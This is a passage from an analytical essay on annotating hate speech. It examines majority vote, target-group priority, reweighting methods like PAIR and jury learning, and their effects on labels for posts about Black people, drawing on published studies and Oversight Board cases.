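The claim about knowledge has some support. Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021), in *Whose Ground Truth?*, cite a survey in which women who had experienced online abuse were more likely than men to identify it as abuse. They also cite research on posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago, where annotators needed to know local language and events. But they note that relevant experience doesn't always match demographic groups.

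Waseem (2016) compared hate-speech labels by feminist and anti-racism activists with labels by amateur crowd workers. According to Denton and colleagues, including the activists' perspectives produced better-aligned models. Fleisig and colleagues report that, in the same study, less experienced annotators were more likely to call a post hate speech. Greater knowledge therefore doesn't always lead people to label more posts as hateful, and it may help them recognise posts that only look hateful.

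The activists qualified through their knowledge and commitments, not their race, so the study is evidence that people outside a target group can acquire relevant expertise. It is weaker evidence that activists' labels are more correct, because activists tend to share political beliefs, which could explain part of the difference, and because calling a model "better aligned" only means that it agrees more with a chosen set of labels.

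Race can be useful evidence of knowledge when nobody has tested annotators directly, but it is only a proxy. An African American who has never seen a new far-right code has no advantage in spotting it over a white researcher who studies the forums where it began. If a short test can show who recognises the code, the test is better evidence than race. The claim about knowledge then supports giving priority to informed annotators, and only the claim about harm supports giving priority to members of the target group.

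The main objection to making labels track harm is based on free expression. The Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions by Facebook's owner Meta, applies international human rights law, which requires restrictions on speech to have clear rules and a legitimate aim, and to be necessary and proportionate. The Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) notes that the law protects even speech that people may find "deeply offensive". In a Kenyan case, the Board overturned Meta's removal of a comment that used the word "tugeges" to criticise a group of voters. Meta had treated the word as a slur, and the Board found that this suppressed political debate.

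One reply is that a platform can still weigh the harm of a post against the value of the speech after the post has been labelled harmful. This reply fails if the platform automatically removes whatever its classifier labels harmful. Someone writing a post also can't know in advance how members of a target group will react, but they can't predict how three strangers will vote either. A published rule gives them better warning than either method.

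Harm can also differ from offence. A polite essay arguing that Black people are dangerous might persuade white employers not to hire them, even if Black readers found it merely tedious. Researchers could ask members of the target group to predict such effects instead of reporting their own reactions. But these effects depend partly on how white employers think, and Black annotators may or may not have special insight into that.

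Even if all three premises hold, the target group may not share a single judgement to prioritise. Chance and colleagues' Black annotators often disagreed about reclaimed slurs. Labelling the invented post by the majority view among Black people would override the 30 percent who don't find it hateful, which repeats the original problem inside a smaller group. Fleisig and colleagues say that members of a group don't all think alike and suggest that posts that divide the target group may need particular care.

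Priority can take stronger or weaker forms. The majority view among Black annotators could decide the label, their votes could count for more, or their objections could send a post to a moderator for a second look. Letting their majority decide is justified only if all three premises hold and Black annotators agree reasonably well with each other. A second look is justified if they sometimes notice something important that others miss, and there is much better evidence for that.

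### Three difficult posts

Three cases show what each standard implies about a panel with no Black member.

| Post | Population's opinion | Target group's judgement | Written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monkey emoji that refers to Black people | Slightly unrepresentative panel | Wrong people | Suitable if they know the code |
| A reclaimed slur between Black friends | Slightly unrepresentative panel | Wrong people | Suitable if they can recognise friendly use |
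| "All white people are racist", by a Black author | Slightly unrepresentative panel | Suitable if its members are white | Suitable if they follow the rule |

There are real examples of the emoji case. In May 2025, a Facebook user in Brazil posted a film scene in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. The user named the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid", added text about boys rising in Brazilian football, and captioned the post with a monkey emoji. In Ireland, a commenter under a video condemning racism looked forward to "glorious fun" in the street with people represented by monkey emojis.

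Meta's policy gives comparisons between Black people and apes as an example of prohibited speech, and its internal guidance lists the monkey emoji. Yet its classifier rated the Brazilian post harmless and didn't detect that the Irish comment was in English. Human reviewers then left both up on appeal. Meta removed them only after the Board took up the cases.

Those reviewers were wrong under the written policy, whatever their race, which the Board didn't give in its decision. Meta blamed ambiguous context, incomplete reviews and language problems, including that the first reviewer of the Brazilian post didn't know Portuguese. A Black reviewer who didn't know Portuguese might have made the same mistake.

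The population's opinion is a poor standard for coded insults. If most people saw only a joke about football transfers, "not hateful" would be the correct label by that standard, even if Black Brazilians clearly understood the insult. A survey could explain the code before asking for opinions, but someone who knows the code would first have to notice it in the text.

The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes an Ecuadorian who affectionately called a friend "my cholo" in a comment. The word has long been an insult for poorer Indigenous and mestizo people, but some have reclaimed it and now use it with pride. Meta removed the comment, then restored it after the Board selected the case. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy allows slurs that people use about themselves or in an empowering way, if the intent is clear.

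The same rule would allow a greeting between Black friends that contains the respelled n-word. To apply it, an annotator needs some idea of who is speaking to whom. Many datasets show only the text, so even a panel that knows the policy perfectly may be unable to apply it. Black annotators might recognise friendly use more often, but they too would be guessing at the speakers' identities. A friendly greeting also attacks nobody, so supporters of the target-group standard have to extend it by giving priority to the group that the word usually insults.

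The last post in the table is by Didi Delgado, a Boston poet and Black Lives Matter activist. In 2017 ProPublica reported that Facebook had removed it and disabled Delgado's account for seven days. Facebook's rules protected every race equally. They protected "white men" as a group but not "black children", because race and sex were protected characteristics and age was not. Under that policy, "hate speech" was the correct label, and adding Black reviewers who followed the rules would not have changed it.

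The legal scholar Danielle Citron objected that such a rule protects "the people who least need it". Facebook answered that it wanted consistent standards worldwide. They disagreed about what the policy should be, so checking how well annotators applied it could not settle the dispute.

The people Delgado criticised are white, so the target-group standard, taken literally, gives white annotators priority and makes an all-white panel ideal. Supporters could avoid this by limiting priority to groups that face discrimination, on the grounds that the post does white people little harm. They could also argue that Black readers can better tell whether "racist" is a personal insult here or a claim about growing up in an unequal society. But this second argument gives priority to the author's group instead of the target group, so harm and knowledge are no longer reasons to prefer the same annotators.

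The population's opinion might have suited Black users better than Facebook's rule did. In 2021 The Washington Post described an internal survey in which more than 10,000 Facebook users rated 75 examples of hate speech. Almost all of the ten they rated worst were attacks on minorities, and five were attacks on Black people. White conservatives whom the researchers visited in Southern states largely agreed. Yet according to a document from April 2020, about 90 percent of the hate speech subject to removal expressed contempt or disgust for white people and men, or called them inferior. The users rated only a small set of chosen posts and weren't asked whether Delgado's was hateful, but their ratings show that a majority can give attacks on a minority more weight than a race-blind rule does.

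### The case for majority vote

Majority vote is transparent, because anyone with the individual votes can recompute the label without trusting a model or deciding whose vote should count for more. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, it is the only rule that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. Every other rule lacks at least one of these properties, so its supporters should explain which one they are giving up and why.

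Having three or five annotators judge each post, whatever their race, is cheap and requires no information about their identities. If a project covered eight target groups and wanted five members of each to judge every post, it would need 40 annotators per post. It could save money by first identifying which group a post targets, but someone could get that wrong. Recording annotators' identities may also put them in danger in countries where their group faces serious persecution, as Fleisig and colleagues note.

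The most important argument is that a platform's rule binds everyone who posts there, so in fairness everyone has a claim to an equal say in it. Giving one group priority would make other users follow norms they had no part in setting, and somebody would have to choose the group. Facebook's researchers faced the problem of choosing when they proposed limiting most automatic removal of hate speech to attacks on five groups: Black, Jewish, Muslim, LGBTQ and mixed-race people. Executives objected that the plan left out others, including women and Mexicans. Axios' *Facebook sidelined hate speech study* (2021) reports that they rejected it and kept to a "politically neutral" position. Fleisig and colleagues criticize majority vote as a default but agree that all members' views matter when a community sets its norms.

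This is a good argument for letting a community choose its rules by majority, but a much weaker one for letting five crowd workers decide what is hateful, because most of the people bound by the rule have no vote. As a sample of public opinion, a panel of five has a margin of error of roughly 44 percentage points. Reducing that to ten points would take about 100 people per post, far more than most dataset projects can afford.

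A community can also vote for a rule against dehumanising speech and then let people who recognise such speech apply the rule. Its members can have an equal vote on the rule without voting on every post, just as citizens of a democracy can elect lawmakers without voting on each court case.

Counting votes is also only partly transparent, because anyone can check the count but not what the voters meant by "hateful". Fleisig and colleagues argue that boundaries that emerge only from aggregated opinions are hard to pin down or contest. Written rules are easier to challenge, provided people can read them. Facebook kept its detailed guidelines secret in 2017, so ProPublica had to rely on internal documents.

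Majority vote is easiest to defend when trained annotators apply a detailed public rule and make independent mistakes. A panel of five with no Black member can then produce correct labels. But if none of them knows what the monkey emoji means in a post about Black footballers, they will unanimously mislabel it. Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse group of annotators even for applying a rule, because guidelines always leave gaps that people fill with their own judgement.

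## Changing who annotates and how much each vote counts

A project can give Black annotators more influence by recruiting more of them, reserving places for them on each panel, or counting their votes more heavily. Recruitment and reserved places produce new judgements. Weighting is cheaper because it only redistributes influence among existing judgements, but it can't add missing opinions.

### Quotas and reserved places

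A quota sets a group's share of the whole annotation pool. POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings came from a quota-sampled pool meant to resemble the US population, according to *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. Even so, about half of five-person panels drawn at random from such a pool have no Black member. A stratified panel avoids this by reserving places for each group.

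In the invented example, 70 percent of Black annotators and 40 percent of others would call the post hateful. If every panel of five had exactly one Black member, 42.1 percent of panels would label it hateful. Random panels from a pool that was 20 percent Black would label it hateful 42.5 percent of the time. Reserving one place for a Black annotator therefore barely changes the vote, but it ensures that a Black annotator judges every post, whereas about a third of the random panels would have no Black member. Researchers need Black annotators' judgements to compare groups or reweight votes later.

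*DICES Dataset* (2023) went further and used the same large panel for every chatbot conversation. It aimed for ten annotators in each of 12 groups, formed by crossing three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories. The final 104 annotators made 36,400 judgements of 350 conversations. Applying this design to HateXplain's 20,148 posts would take about 2.1 million judgements instead of the 60,000 that its three-person panels supplied.

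Reserving places for Black annotators also shifts work onto them. If they make up 7 percent of a pool and fill one place in five, each Black annotator labels about 3.3 times as many posts as each non-Black annotator. If they fill half the places, each labels about 13 times as many.

### Panels with members of the target group

Goyal and colleagues gave every comment to the same three annotator pools, regardless of topic. *ModelCitizens* instead matched annotators to each post. It includes 2,520 machine-generated posts about eight groups and another 4,302 items made by having GPT-4o write short conversations around those posts. Three members of the target group and three non-members rated each item from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic), for a total of about 40,000 ratings. Scores above 3 counted as toxic.

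The annotators rated how toxic a post would be to the target group. Annotators outside that group therefore had to estimate other people's reactions rather than report their own opinion or apply a definition.

Group members and non-members gave different labels to 27.5 percent of posts. Non-members saw harm where members saw none more often than the reverse, including in posts about Black people. Posts about Asian people showed the opposite pattern. Overall disagreement was highest on posts about Black and LGBTQ+ people.

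Some of the 27.5 percent disagreement must be due to chance. If members and non-members held identical views and 30 percent of each group would call a post toxic, the majority votes of three members and three non-members would still differ 34 percent of the time. If only 10 percent would call it toxic, they would differ 5 percent of the time. Chance is a weaker explanation for why the disagreements lean in one direction.

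Missing context may partly explain disagreement over posts about Black people. When annotators saw posts inside a conversation, disagreement fell for posts about Black and Asian people but rose for posts about the other six groups. However, GPT-4o wrote these conversations to make each post look either hostile or harmless, so real threads might have a different effect.

The Black members may also have been few and unrepresentative. According to the published breakdown, 96.9 percent were Christian, 3.1 percent were not religious and 34.4 percent were LGBTQ+. These percentages would fit a group of 32. A racial quota doesn't balance a panel's religion, sexuality or beliefs, any of which could affect ratings.

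### Training on members' labels

The researchers trained separate versions of the language model Llama 3.1 8B on each side's labels and on a majority vote of both. They then measured how often each version matched the members' labels on 669 test posts.

| Labels used for training | Agreement with members' labels |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Non-members' | 72.3% |
| Majority of both | 74.9% |
| Members' | 75.2% |

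Most of the improvement came from training on labels, regardless of who provided them. Replacing non-members' labels with the mixed group's majority labels gained 2.6 percentage points, or about 17 posts. Removing the non-members gained another 0.3 points, or about two posts, which is far too few to show that members' labels are better than mixed ones.

The test also favours the members' labels, because it uses them as the correct answers. This is reasonable if labels should record the target group's judgement, but the test can't show that they should. Members also made up half of every mixed panel, so the experiment doesn't test panels where they are heavily outnumbered.

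Judging by the percentages, the test set contained 71 posts about Black people. The model trained on members' labels agreed with members on 51 of them, up from 42 before training. OpenAI's o4-mini, a general-purpose model from 2025 without this training, agreed on 53.

A friendly AAE post has no target group, so a project would have to choose annotators from the author's group instead. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) describes a dataset whose final emotion labels come only from the votes of annotators in the AAE-speaking community. These annotators saw most emotions in the tweets more often than outsiders did. The exception was disgust, which outsiders saw more often in tweets with many features of AAE. Mistaking ordinary AAE for disgust could plausibly lead someone to call it offensive, but the study didn't cover offensiveness or hate.

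### Copying votes to match the population

Survey researchers have long dealt with samples that don't resemble the population. If a poll reaches too few young people, they give each young respondent's answer more weight. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, adapt this to annotation. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), has four steps:

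1. Divide each group's share of the population by its share of the annotation pool. The result is its post-stratification weight.
2. Multiply all the weights by the same constant, if necessary, so that rounding won't distort them too much.
3. Round each weight to a whole number.
4. Copy each annotation until it appears that many times in the training data.

The calculation assumes an annotator pool that is 7 percent Black, a population that is 13 percent Black, and a constant of 1.

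| | Black annotators | Other annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 13% | 87% |
| Share of pool | 7% | 93% |
| Weight | 1.86 | 0.94 |
| Rounded weight | 2 | 1 |
| Annotations per 100, before copying | 7 | 93 |
| Annotations after copying | 14 | 93 |
| Share after copying | 13.1% | 86.9% |

Rounding works well here but not always. If 9.2 percent of annotators are Black, as the race entries in the Berkeley corpus suggest, their weight is 1.41, which rounds to 1 and changes nothing. Doubling the weights first gives 2.83 for Black annotators and 1.92 for everyone else. These round to 3 and 2 and bring the Black share to 13.2 percent. Engineers could also avoid rounding by using the exact weights during training, an option that Eckman and colleagues mention but didn't test.

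The classifier learns from individual annotations, so outvoted judgements stay in the data. This means PAIR can't repair a dataset that contains only majority labels. It also needs each annotator's race, which many of the datasets surveyed by Wang and colleagues don't report.

### A simulation with 3,000 tweets

Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR on 3,000 tweets, using 12 real judgements of each tweet to estimate how many people would find it offensive or hateful. They then split a hypothetical population evenly into two types of annotator. Type A was β percentage points less likely than average to object to a tweet, and type B was β points more likely, with β ranging from 5 to 30.

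The researchers trained the language model RoBERTa on four versions of the data. The representative version had six type A and six type B annotations per tweet. One skewed version had six of type A and three of type B, and the other had nine and three. For the corrected version, the researchers started with six and three and copied the three type B annotations.

They judged the models in two ways. The first was calibration, or how closely a model's predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. They measured the average gap between the predicted probability and the share of annotators who objected, so a lower number is better. The second was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that have the label) and recall (the share of posts with the label that the model flags):

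F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The hate-speech classifier from Davidson's 2017 study, with a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.61, has an F1 of 0.51.

For offensive language, the skewed pools made calibration worse, and the damage grew with β. They hardly changed F1. The arithmetic of the simulation explains why. Suppose a share p of the population would call a tweet offensive. As long as p is at least β away from both 0 and 1, the average label is

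p − β/3 with six type A and three type B annotations

p − β/2 with nine and three

If β is 0.30 and 70 percent of people would find a tweet offensive, the more skewed pool gives an average of 55 percent. A model that learns this average is off by 15 points, which hurts its calibration, but it still classifies the tweet as offensive. Only tweets that between 50 and 65 percent of people find offensive are misclassified. F1 depends on the classifications, so most of the distortion doesn't affect it.

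Copying the type B annotations restored the average to p and made calibration almost as good as with the representative data. This would help a platform that ranks posts for moderators by probability, but would make little difference to one that removes everything above 50 percent.

The results for hate speech were worse. Copying did not improve calibration across the full set of tweets, and for some values of β, the skewed models were better calibrated than the representative one. Eckman and colleagues suggest that the design of the simulation and the rarity of the hateful label, which made up only 16.7 percent of annotations, are responsible.

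A tweet that none of the 12 original annotators called hateful illustrates the design problem. With β at 0.20, type B annotators call it hateful 20 percent of the time, while the rate for type A annotators can't fall below zero. The average rate is then 10 percent in the representative data and 5 percent in the more skewed data. If the researchers compared predictions with the original share of zero, as their formula indicates, the skewed data would look more accurate.

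This problem disappears for ambiguous tweets, which 40 to 60 percent of the original annotators called hateful. On these, the researchers saw signs that the corrected and representative models performed similarly and that both outperformed the skewed ones. This is encouraging because annotators' backgrounds probably matter most for ambiguous posts, but the result comes from only 360 tweets.

The simulation doesn't show that PAIR would correct racial bias, because its two types of annotator differ by a fixed amount in the same direction on nearly every tweet, while real Black and non-Black annotators overlap widely and disagree in both directions. Eckman and colleagues note that weighting reduces bias only if the characteristic used to set the weights is related to the annotations, and annotators' beliefs often predict ratings better than race does. Weighting by race also assumes that the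 Black people in the pool judge posts much as Black people outside it would.

Every simulated tweet also had three annotations from the underrepresented type. In real datasets with three annotators per post, most posts have no Black annotator, so copying Black annotators' labels adds nothing to those posts. A classifier might still apply what it learns from the copied annotations to similar posts, but there are no annotations to copy for a coded insult that Black annotators never saw.

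### How far weights can go

*A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) lists several alternatives to weighting groups by their census share, including giving every group equal influence, favouring members of the target group, and following a platform's policy. The paper applies the weights to a model's predictions for each group, but a project can weight annotators' votes in the same ways.

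Heavy weights make the result less reliable, because more of it depends on a few people. Survey statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

This is roughly the number of equally weighted answers that would give an equally precise average. The next table applies it to 100 annotations of the invented post, seven of them by Black annotators, and treats all other annotators as one group.

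| Aim of the weights | Black share of influence | Weight of a Black vote relative to another vote | Average soft label | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 7% | 1 | 42% | 100 |
| Match the census | 13% | 2 | 44% | 95 |
| Equal influence for four racial groups | 25% | 4.4 | 48% | 67 |
| Half members, half non-members | 50% | 13 | 55% | 26 |
| Target group only | 100% | others don't count | 70% | 7 |

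Weighting annotations to match the census reduces precision only a little, but it barely changes the label. The weights that push the label above 50 percent make it depend largely on seven annotations. A project that wants to give priority to the target group's judgement therefore needs to recruit more annotators from that group.

### Racism labels from 24 volunteers

A Spanish dataset shows how hard it is to repair labels when there are few votes. For a 2022 competition on detecting racism, 24 volunteers, three of them Black, labelled 5,672 tweets. Reyero Lobo, Mensio and colleagues (2022) report in *Estimating Ground Truth in a Low-labelled Data Regime* that 59 percent of the tweets had only one label, so there was no vote to take on them. Agreement between annotators was close to chance, and some contradicted themselves when they saw the same tweet twice.

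The researchers compared three ways to prepare the training labels: keeping every individual label, taking a majority vote, and taking a weighted vote that put more trust in tweets with more labels. The weights depended on the number of labels, not on race. The table shows how the best classifier from each approach did on the competition's 59 test tweets, with error counts calculated from the published percentages.

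| Training labels | F1 | Harmless tweets flagged | Racist tweets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All individual labels | 0.905 | 2 | 3 |
| Majority vote | 0.866 | 7 | 1 |
| Weighted vote | 0.900 | 6 | 0 |

Reyero Lobo and colleagues prefer the weighted vote, mainly because it had the highest average F1 across this test and a larger one. But in the larger test, they scored each classifier against labels made by its own method, so those scores aren't comparable. On the shared test, keeping every label did about as well as the weighted vote. It produced fewer false alarms but missed three racist tweets that the weighted vote caught.

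The aggregated versions generally worked better when the researchers counted evenly split tweets as racist. The researchers suggest that the annotators were too permissive, possibly because only three were Black. This remains a guess, because they knew the annotators' race but didn't compare the Black volunteers' labels with the others'. The tweets also concerned groups other than Black people. One example in the paper involves a girl killed in Pakistan and another involves Moroccan stowaways, and a Black volunteer in Spain has no obvious advantage in judging either.

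### The burden on Black annotators

Giving Black annotators more places on panels that judge anti-Black posts also exposes them to more abuse. In *Emotional Toll and Coping Strategies*, AlEmadi and Zaghouani reviewed earlier research and found that prolonged exposure to hate speech harms annotators' mental and physical health. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) also describes psychological distress among part-time and full-time workers who handle harmful content.

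The harm may be greater when the abuse targets the annotator's own group. *Social media use, online racism, and mental health among Black Emerging Adults* cites a theory that racism takes a psychological toll on the people it targets, directly or indirectly. The paper studies young Black people who encounter racism online, not people paid to label it. A direct test would track how labeling the same posts affects Black and non-Black annotators.

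For *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed US workers on Mechanical Turk and analysed 148 valid responses. Nearly a quarter said offensive content makes them decide not to complete a task, and a fifth said they answer questions about such content untruthfully. These figures aren't broken down by race.

Recruiting from a small community can also be slow. Chance and colleagues wanted 15 annotators for each of three reclaimed slurs. After more than six months of screening, they invited 11 people to label posts containing the n-word. Six finished, although the task paid a $45 gift card. The paper doesn't establish why the others dropped out.

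*NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024) recommends telling annotators the purpose of the research, limiting annotation to three hours a day, scheduling regular breaks and holding meetings where people can raise problems. It calls these precautions "enough" to protect annotators' mental health, which seems too confident given the harms other researchers describe. Muhumuza and colleagues also recommend proper pay, clear content warnings, voluntary participation and mental-health support. *ModelCitizens* paid at least $16 an hour, limited sessions to about half an hour, and gave annotators warnings and a guide to mental-health resources.

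Hourly rates can overstate what people earn. Denton and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in which crowdworkers spent 18 unpaid minutes for every paid hour, partly on finding tasks. At that ratio, a $16 hourly rate works out to about $12.30 per hour worked. US minimum-wage law doesn't protect these workers, because they are independent contractors.

### One person speaking for a group

Reserving a single place for a Black annotator can become tokenism, with one person standing in for all Black people. On the invented post, one Black annotator would disagree with the majority of Black people 30 percent of the time. The majority vote of three Black annotators would do so 22 percent of the time, and that of five 16 percent. Doubling a lone annotator's vote doubles its effect even when their opinion is unrepresentative.

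Selecting annotators for their identity may also change labels less than expected. In *Activating the Annotator*, half of the 104 annotators had direct experience of the subject of the posts they judged, such as migration or belonging to a minority religion. They found the posts more personally relevant than the other annotators did, but the two groups' harm ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.61).

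A short conversation about their own experiences before labelling did raise annotators' harm ratings, which averaged 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for those who didn't have the conversation (p = 0.029). Annotators who had it also agreed with one another less, which suggests that it didn't just lead everyone to the same answer, though it may have made them think the researchers expected them to find harm. The study covered immigration, religion and gender but not race, and a larger sample might have revealed a modest effect of selection. The result is still a reason for projects to ask annotators what they know about a subject as well as which group they belong to.

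### Privacy and false answers

Reserved places and weights both depend on annotators disclosing their race truthfully. Among the workers Huang and colleagues surveyed, 52 percent said they answer questions about age untruthfully, 41.5 percent said so about gender and 32 percent about education. About 80 percent said they would give a false answer if they felt a question violated their privacy. The published figures don't include race, and workers who admit to giving false answers may not do so every time.

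Even a low rate of false answers can undermine the correction for a small group. Suppose 7 percent of a pool is Black and 2 percent of the other annotators falsely select "Black". The recorded share rises to 8.9 percent, and about one in five annotators recorded as Black is not Black. PAIR would calculate a weight of 1.47, round it to 1 and copy nothing, although the real Black share is 7 percent.

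Workers have reasons to be careful about sharing personal information. Each Mechanical Turk account has an identifying number that requesters receive with the answers. Huang and colleagues warn that a simple web search for this number can reveal a person's name, photographs and product reviews. They advise researchers to delete the numbers before analysing the data, collect as little personal information as possible, explain why they need it and let people decline to answer.

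Denton and colleagues recommend publishing aggregate statistics about the annotation pool. This protects individuals better than listing each person's traits, but outside researchers can't weight individual votes using totals alone. If the weighted data is published instead, and PAIR has copied only Black annotators' labels, the duplicates reveal which labels are theirs. A reader who can link those labels to a person then learns that person's race.

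### Hiring by race

In the United States, reserving paid work for one race may also be legally risky. Tarantolo (2006), in *From Employment to Contract*, explains that many independent contractors fall outside Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. Tarantolo proposes protecting them with Section 1981, another federal law, which forbids racial discrimination in making and enforcing contracts. Crowdworkers are usually contractors, so a requester who opens a task only to Black workers could be accused of refusing contracts to others because of race.

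The article is 20 years old and doesn't discuss annotation, so it doesn't settle whether a court would object to such a task. Weighting votes after everyone has had the same chance to work avoids this particular question because it doesn't restrict who gets a contract.

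## Predicting the missing judgements with models

Weighting can't supply a Black annotator's judgement of a post that no Black annotator saw. Researchers can try to predict that judgement with a model, using either the labels Black annotators gave to other posts or what a language model has learned about Black people in general. The predictions cost little to produce and don't expose annotators to abuse. But only real Black annotators' judgements can show whether the predictions are right, and most published results don't separately report how well the two match.

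### One output for each annotator

An ordinary classifier learns one label per post. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, instead trained a model to predict each annotator's label as a separate task. The tasks share the part of the network that turns text into numbers, and each annotator has a separate small output layer, or head. The trained model can predict how every annotator in the dataset would label every post, including posts they never saw. It also estimates its uncertainty, and the researchers found that this estimate tracked disagreement among annotators better than traditional methods did.

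Predicting the missing judgements completes each panel but doesn't change who is in the pool. In the invented example from earlier, if 7 percent of the pool is Black and the model predicts everyone correctly, 42 percent of the predicted votes are for "hateful", so a majority vote over the whole pool always gives "not hateful". To get Black annotators' judgement, a user has to select the model heads that predict their votes, which requires a record of annotators' race.

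Each head also needs enough labels from its annotator. Zhang and Çöltekin tested this design on the Berkeley corpus, where most people labelled about 20 posts or fewer. Its F1 score for predicting individual labels was 0.609 for white annotators and 0.605 for all others. Their own model, which uses annotators' demographics instead of separate heads, scored higher for both groups, at 0.731 and 0.699, but the gap between them grew from 0.004 to 0.032. One possible reason is that the model learned from four times as many labels by white annotators as by the others. The scores for the others combine Black annotators with everyone else who isn't white, so they only roughly indicate how well the models predict Black annotators' labels.

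Another way around the shortage of labels is to group annotators who tend to agree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that training on a few such clusters worked better than majority vote or a separate model for each annotator. The clusters are based on people's labels, not their race. If Black annotators disagree with one another as much as other annotators do, they will be scattered across several clusters, and none will represent them as a group.

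### Contested posts in HateXplain

Muhumuza and colleagues trained a separate head on HateXplain for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. They classified each new post by averaging the heads' predicted probabilities. The table compares this method with the same language model trained on majority labels and on soft labels.

| Test posts | Majority labels | Soft labels | One head per annotator |
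|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Annotators disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Annotators disagreed, final label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |

Neither alternative recovered accuracy on contested posts, and separate heads made it worse. But they lowered the model's average confidence in wrong answers at the boundary between hateful and offensive posts to 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the model trained on majority labels.

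The researchers conclude that the problem has to be fixed earlier, when people design the annotation. They suggest using a graded scale of harm and recruiting annotators from the communities that the posts concern. That may be good advice, but this test only weakly supports it, because it treats the majority label as the right answer. When a panel splits two to one, a randomly chosen member of the panel matches the majority only two times in three. A model has no access to the votes of those three people, so 58 percent is a smaller failure than it seems. The averaged heads also estimate the opinion of 106 people, which can reasonably differ from the vote of three.

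Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging brings back much of the problem that separate heads were meant to avoid. On contested posts, the model's label matched an outvoted annotator 30.7 percent of the time, barely more than the 29.1 percent for the model trained on majority labels. Since HateXplain doesn't record annotators' race, the researchers couldn't check the predictions against Black annotators' labels or give those annotators' heads more weight.

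### Choosing the jury

Jury learning keeps the individual predictions but lets a user decide whose count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, describe a system that works in four steps:

1. The user sets the make-up of a jury, for example six Black and six white members.
2. The system fills the seats at random with annotators from the dataset who fit the description.
3. It predicts each juror's rating of the post and averages the ratings.
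4. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median of the averages.

If Black annotators would rate a post's toxicity 3 out of 4 on average and other annotators would rate it 2, a jury of 12 with one Black member would average about 2.1, and one with six Black members would average 2.5. The user can see how the result changes with the jury. The 14 percent change in toxicity classifications that *The Consensus Trap* cites comes from this work. It shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new classifications were better.

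Fleisig and colleagues report the system's average error in predicting individual ratings in Kumar's toxicity data, on a scale from 0 to 4. The error was 0.61 when the model was given the annotator's identity and 0.81 when it was given only the annotator's demographics. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to depend on information about the individual. The data include real Black annotators, about one in eight of Kumar's pool, but the error for them could be larger than the average.

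Jury seats can only go to people in the dataset. The Spanish racism data has three Black volunteers, so a user who asked for a jury of 12 Black members would get predictions of only those three people's opinions.

Fleisig and colleagues raise a different objection in *When the Majority is Wrong*. A user who doesn't recognise whom a post attacks can't choose a suitable jury, and one who does may pick jurors likely to agree with them. The paper's own method doesn't leave this choice to the user.

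### Predicting the target group's ratings

*When the Majority is Wrong* combines two models. The first predicts which group or groups a post could harm. It was trained on the Social Bias Frames dataset, whose annotators had written down the target of each post. The second, trained on Kumar's data, predicts how offensive a particular person would find the post, from 0 to 4. Its input is the text, a sentence about the person's demographics, and another about their experience of online content, such as whether they have been a target of toxic comments.

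For a post about Black people, the procedure is:

1. Predict the target group, here "Black".
2. Find the annotators whose descriptions include that word.
3. Predict each one's rating and average the results.
4. Compare the average with the majority's opinion, and send the post to a human moderator if they differ.

The researchers tested the predictions against ratings by real members of the target groups. The baseline model takes only the text as input and predicts the average rating given by everyone who labelled it.

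| Average error for target-group members | Text only | With demographics and survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Their average rating of a post | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Their individual ratings | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Ratings of posts they found at least somewhat offensive | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| How much their ratings varied | 1.69 | 1.22 |

The error in predicting a group's average rating fell by 22 percent but was still more than half a point on a five-point scale. These measures also don't show how often the target group really disagrees with the majority on the posts that step 4 flags.

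The test included Black annotators' ratings of posts about Black people, but the table pools them with other groups' ratings of posts about themselves, such as women's ratings of posts about women. The paper lists the five kinds of annotator for whom the error was lowest (under 0.66) and the five for whom it was highest (over 1.24). Black annotators are on neither list, so the error for them was probably between these figures, a range too wide to be much use.

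Knowing only an annotator's race did not improve Fleisig and colleagues' predictions of individual ratings. The error across the whole pool was 0.88, the same as with no information about the annotator. They still rank race as the second most useful single feature, after the belief that toxic comments are a problem, which lowered the error to 0.87. Models given only gender, education or politics did worse, at about 1.0. A model should be able to ignore a useless feature, so these higher errors suggest that training was unstable and that small differences between features mean little. Combining race with belief about toxic comments and social media use brought the error down to 0.79, as low as the full set of demographic questions did.

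The model may also have used the descriptions to identify individual annotators, as Orlikowski and colleagues' model apparently did. Fewer than 9 percent of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one annotator, and the researchers appear to have divided the data by comment, not by annotator. If so, most annotators in the test data had about 18 other ratings in the training data. The method is meant to predict the judgements of Black people who aren't in the data, and testing that would require excluding all ratings from some Black annotators during training.

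The model can also misidentify the groups a comment targets. On 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, its answer was exactly right for 58 percent and at least partly right for 81 percent. A third of the groups it missed were targeted because of their race. It could easily miss an attack such as a monkey emoji in a post about Black footballers, and then no Black annotator's rating would enter the calculation.

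Fleisig and colleagues suggest using the method to find posts that need more labels from a particular community, and don't present it as a replacement for Black annotators.

### Language models as cheap annotators

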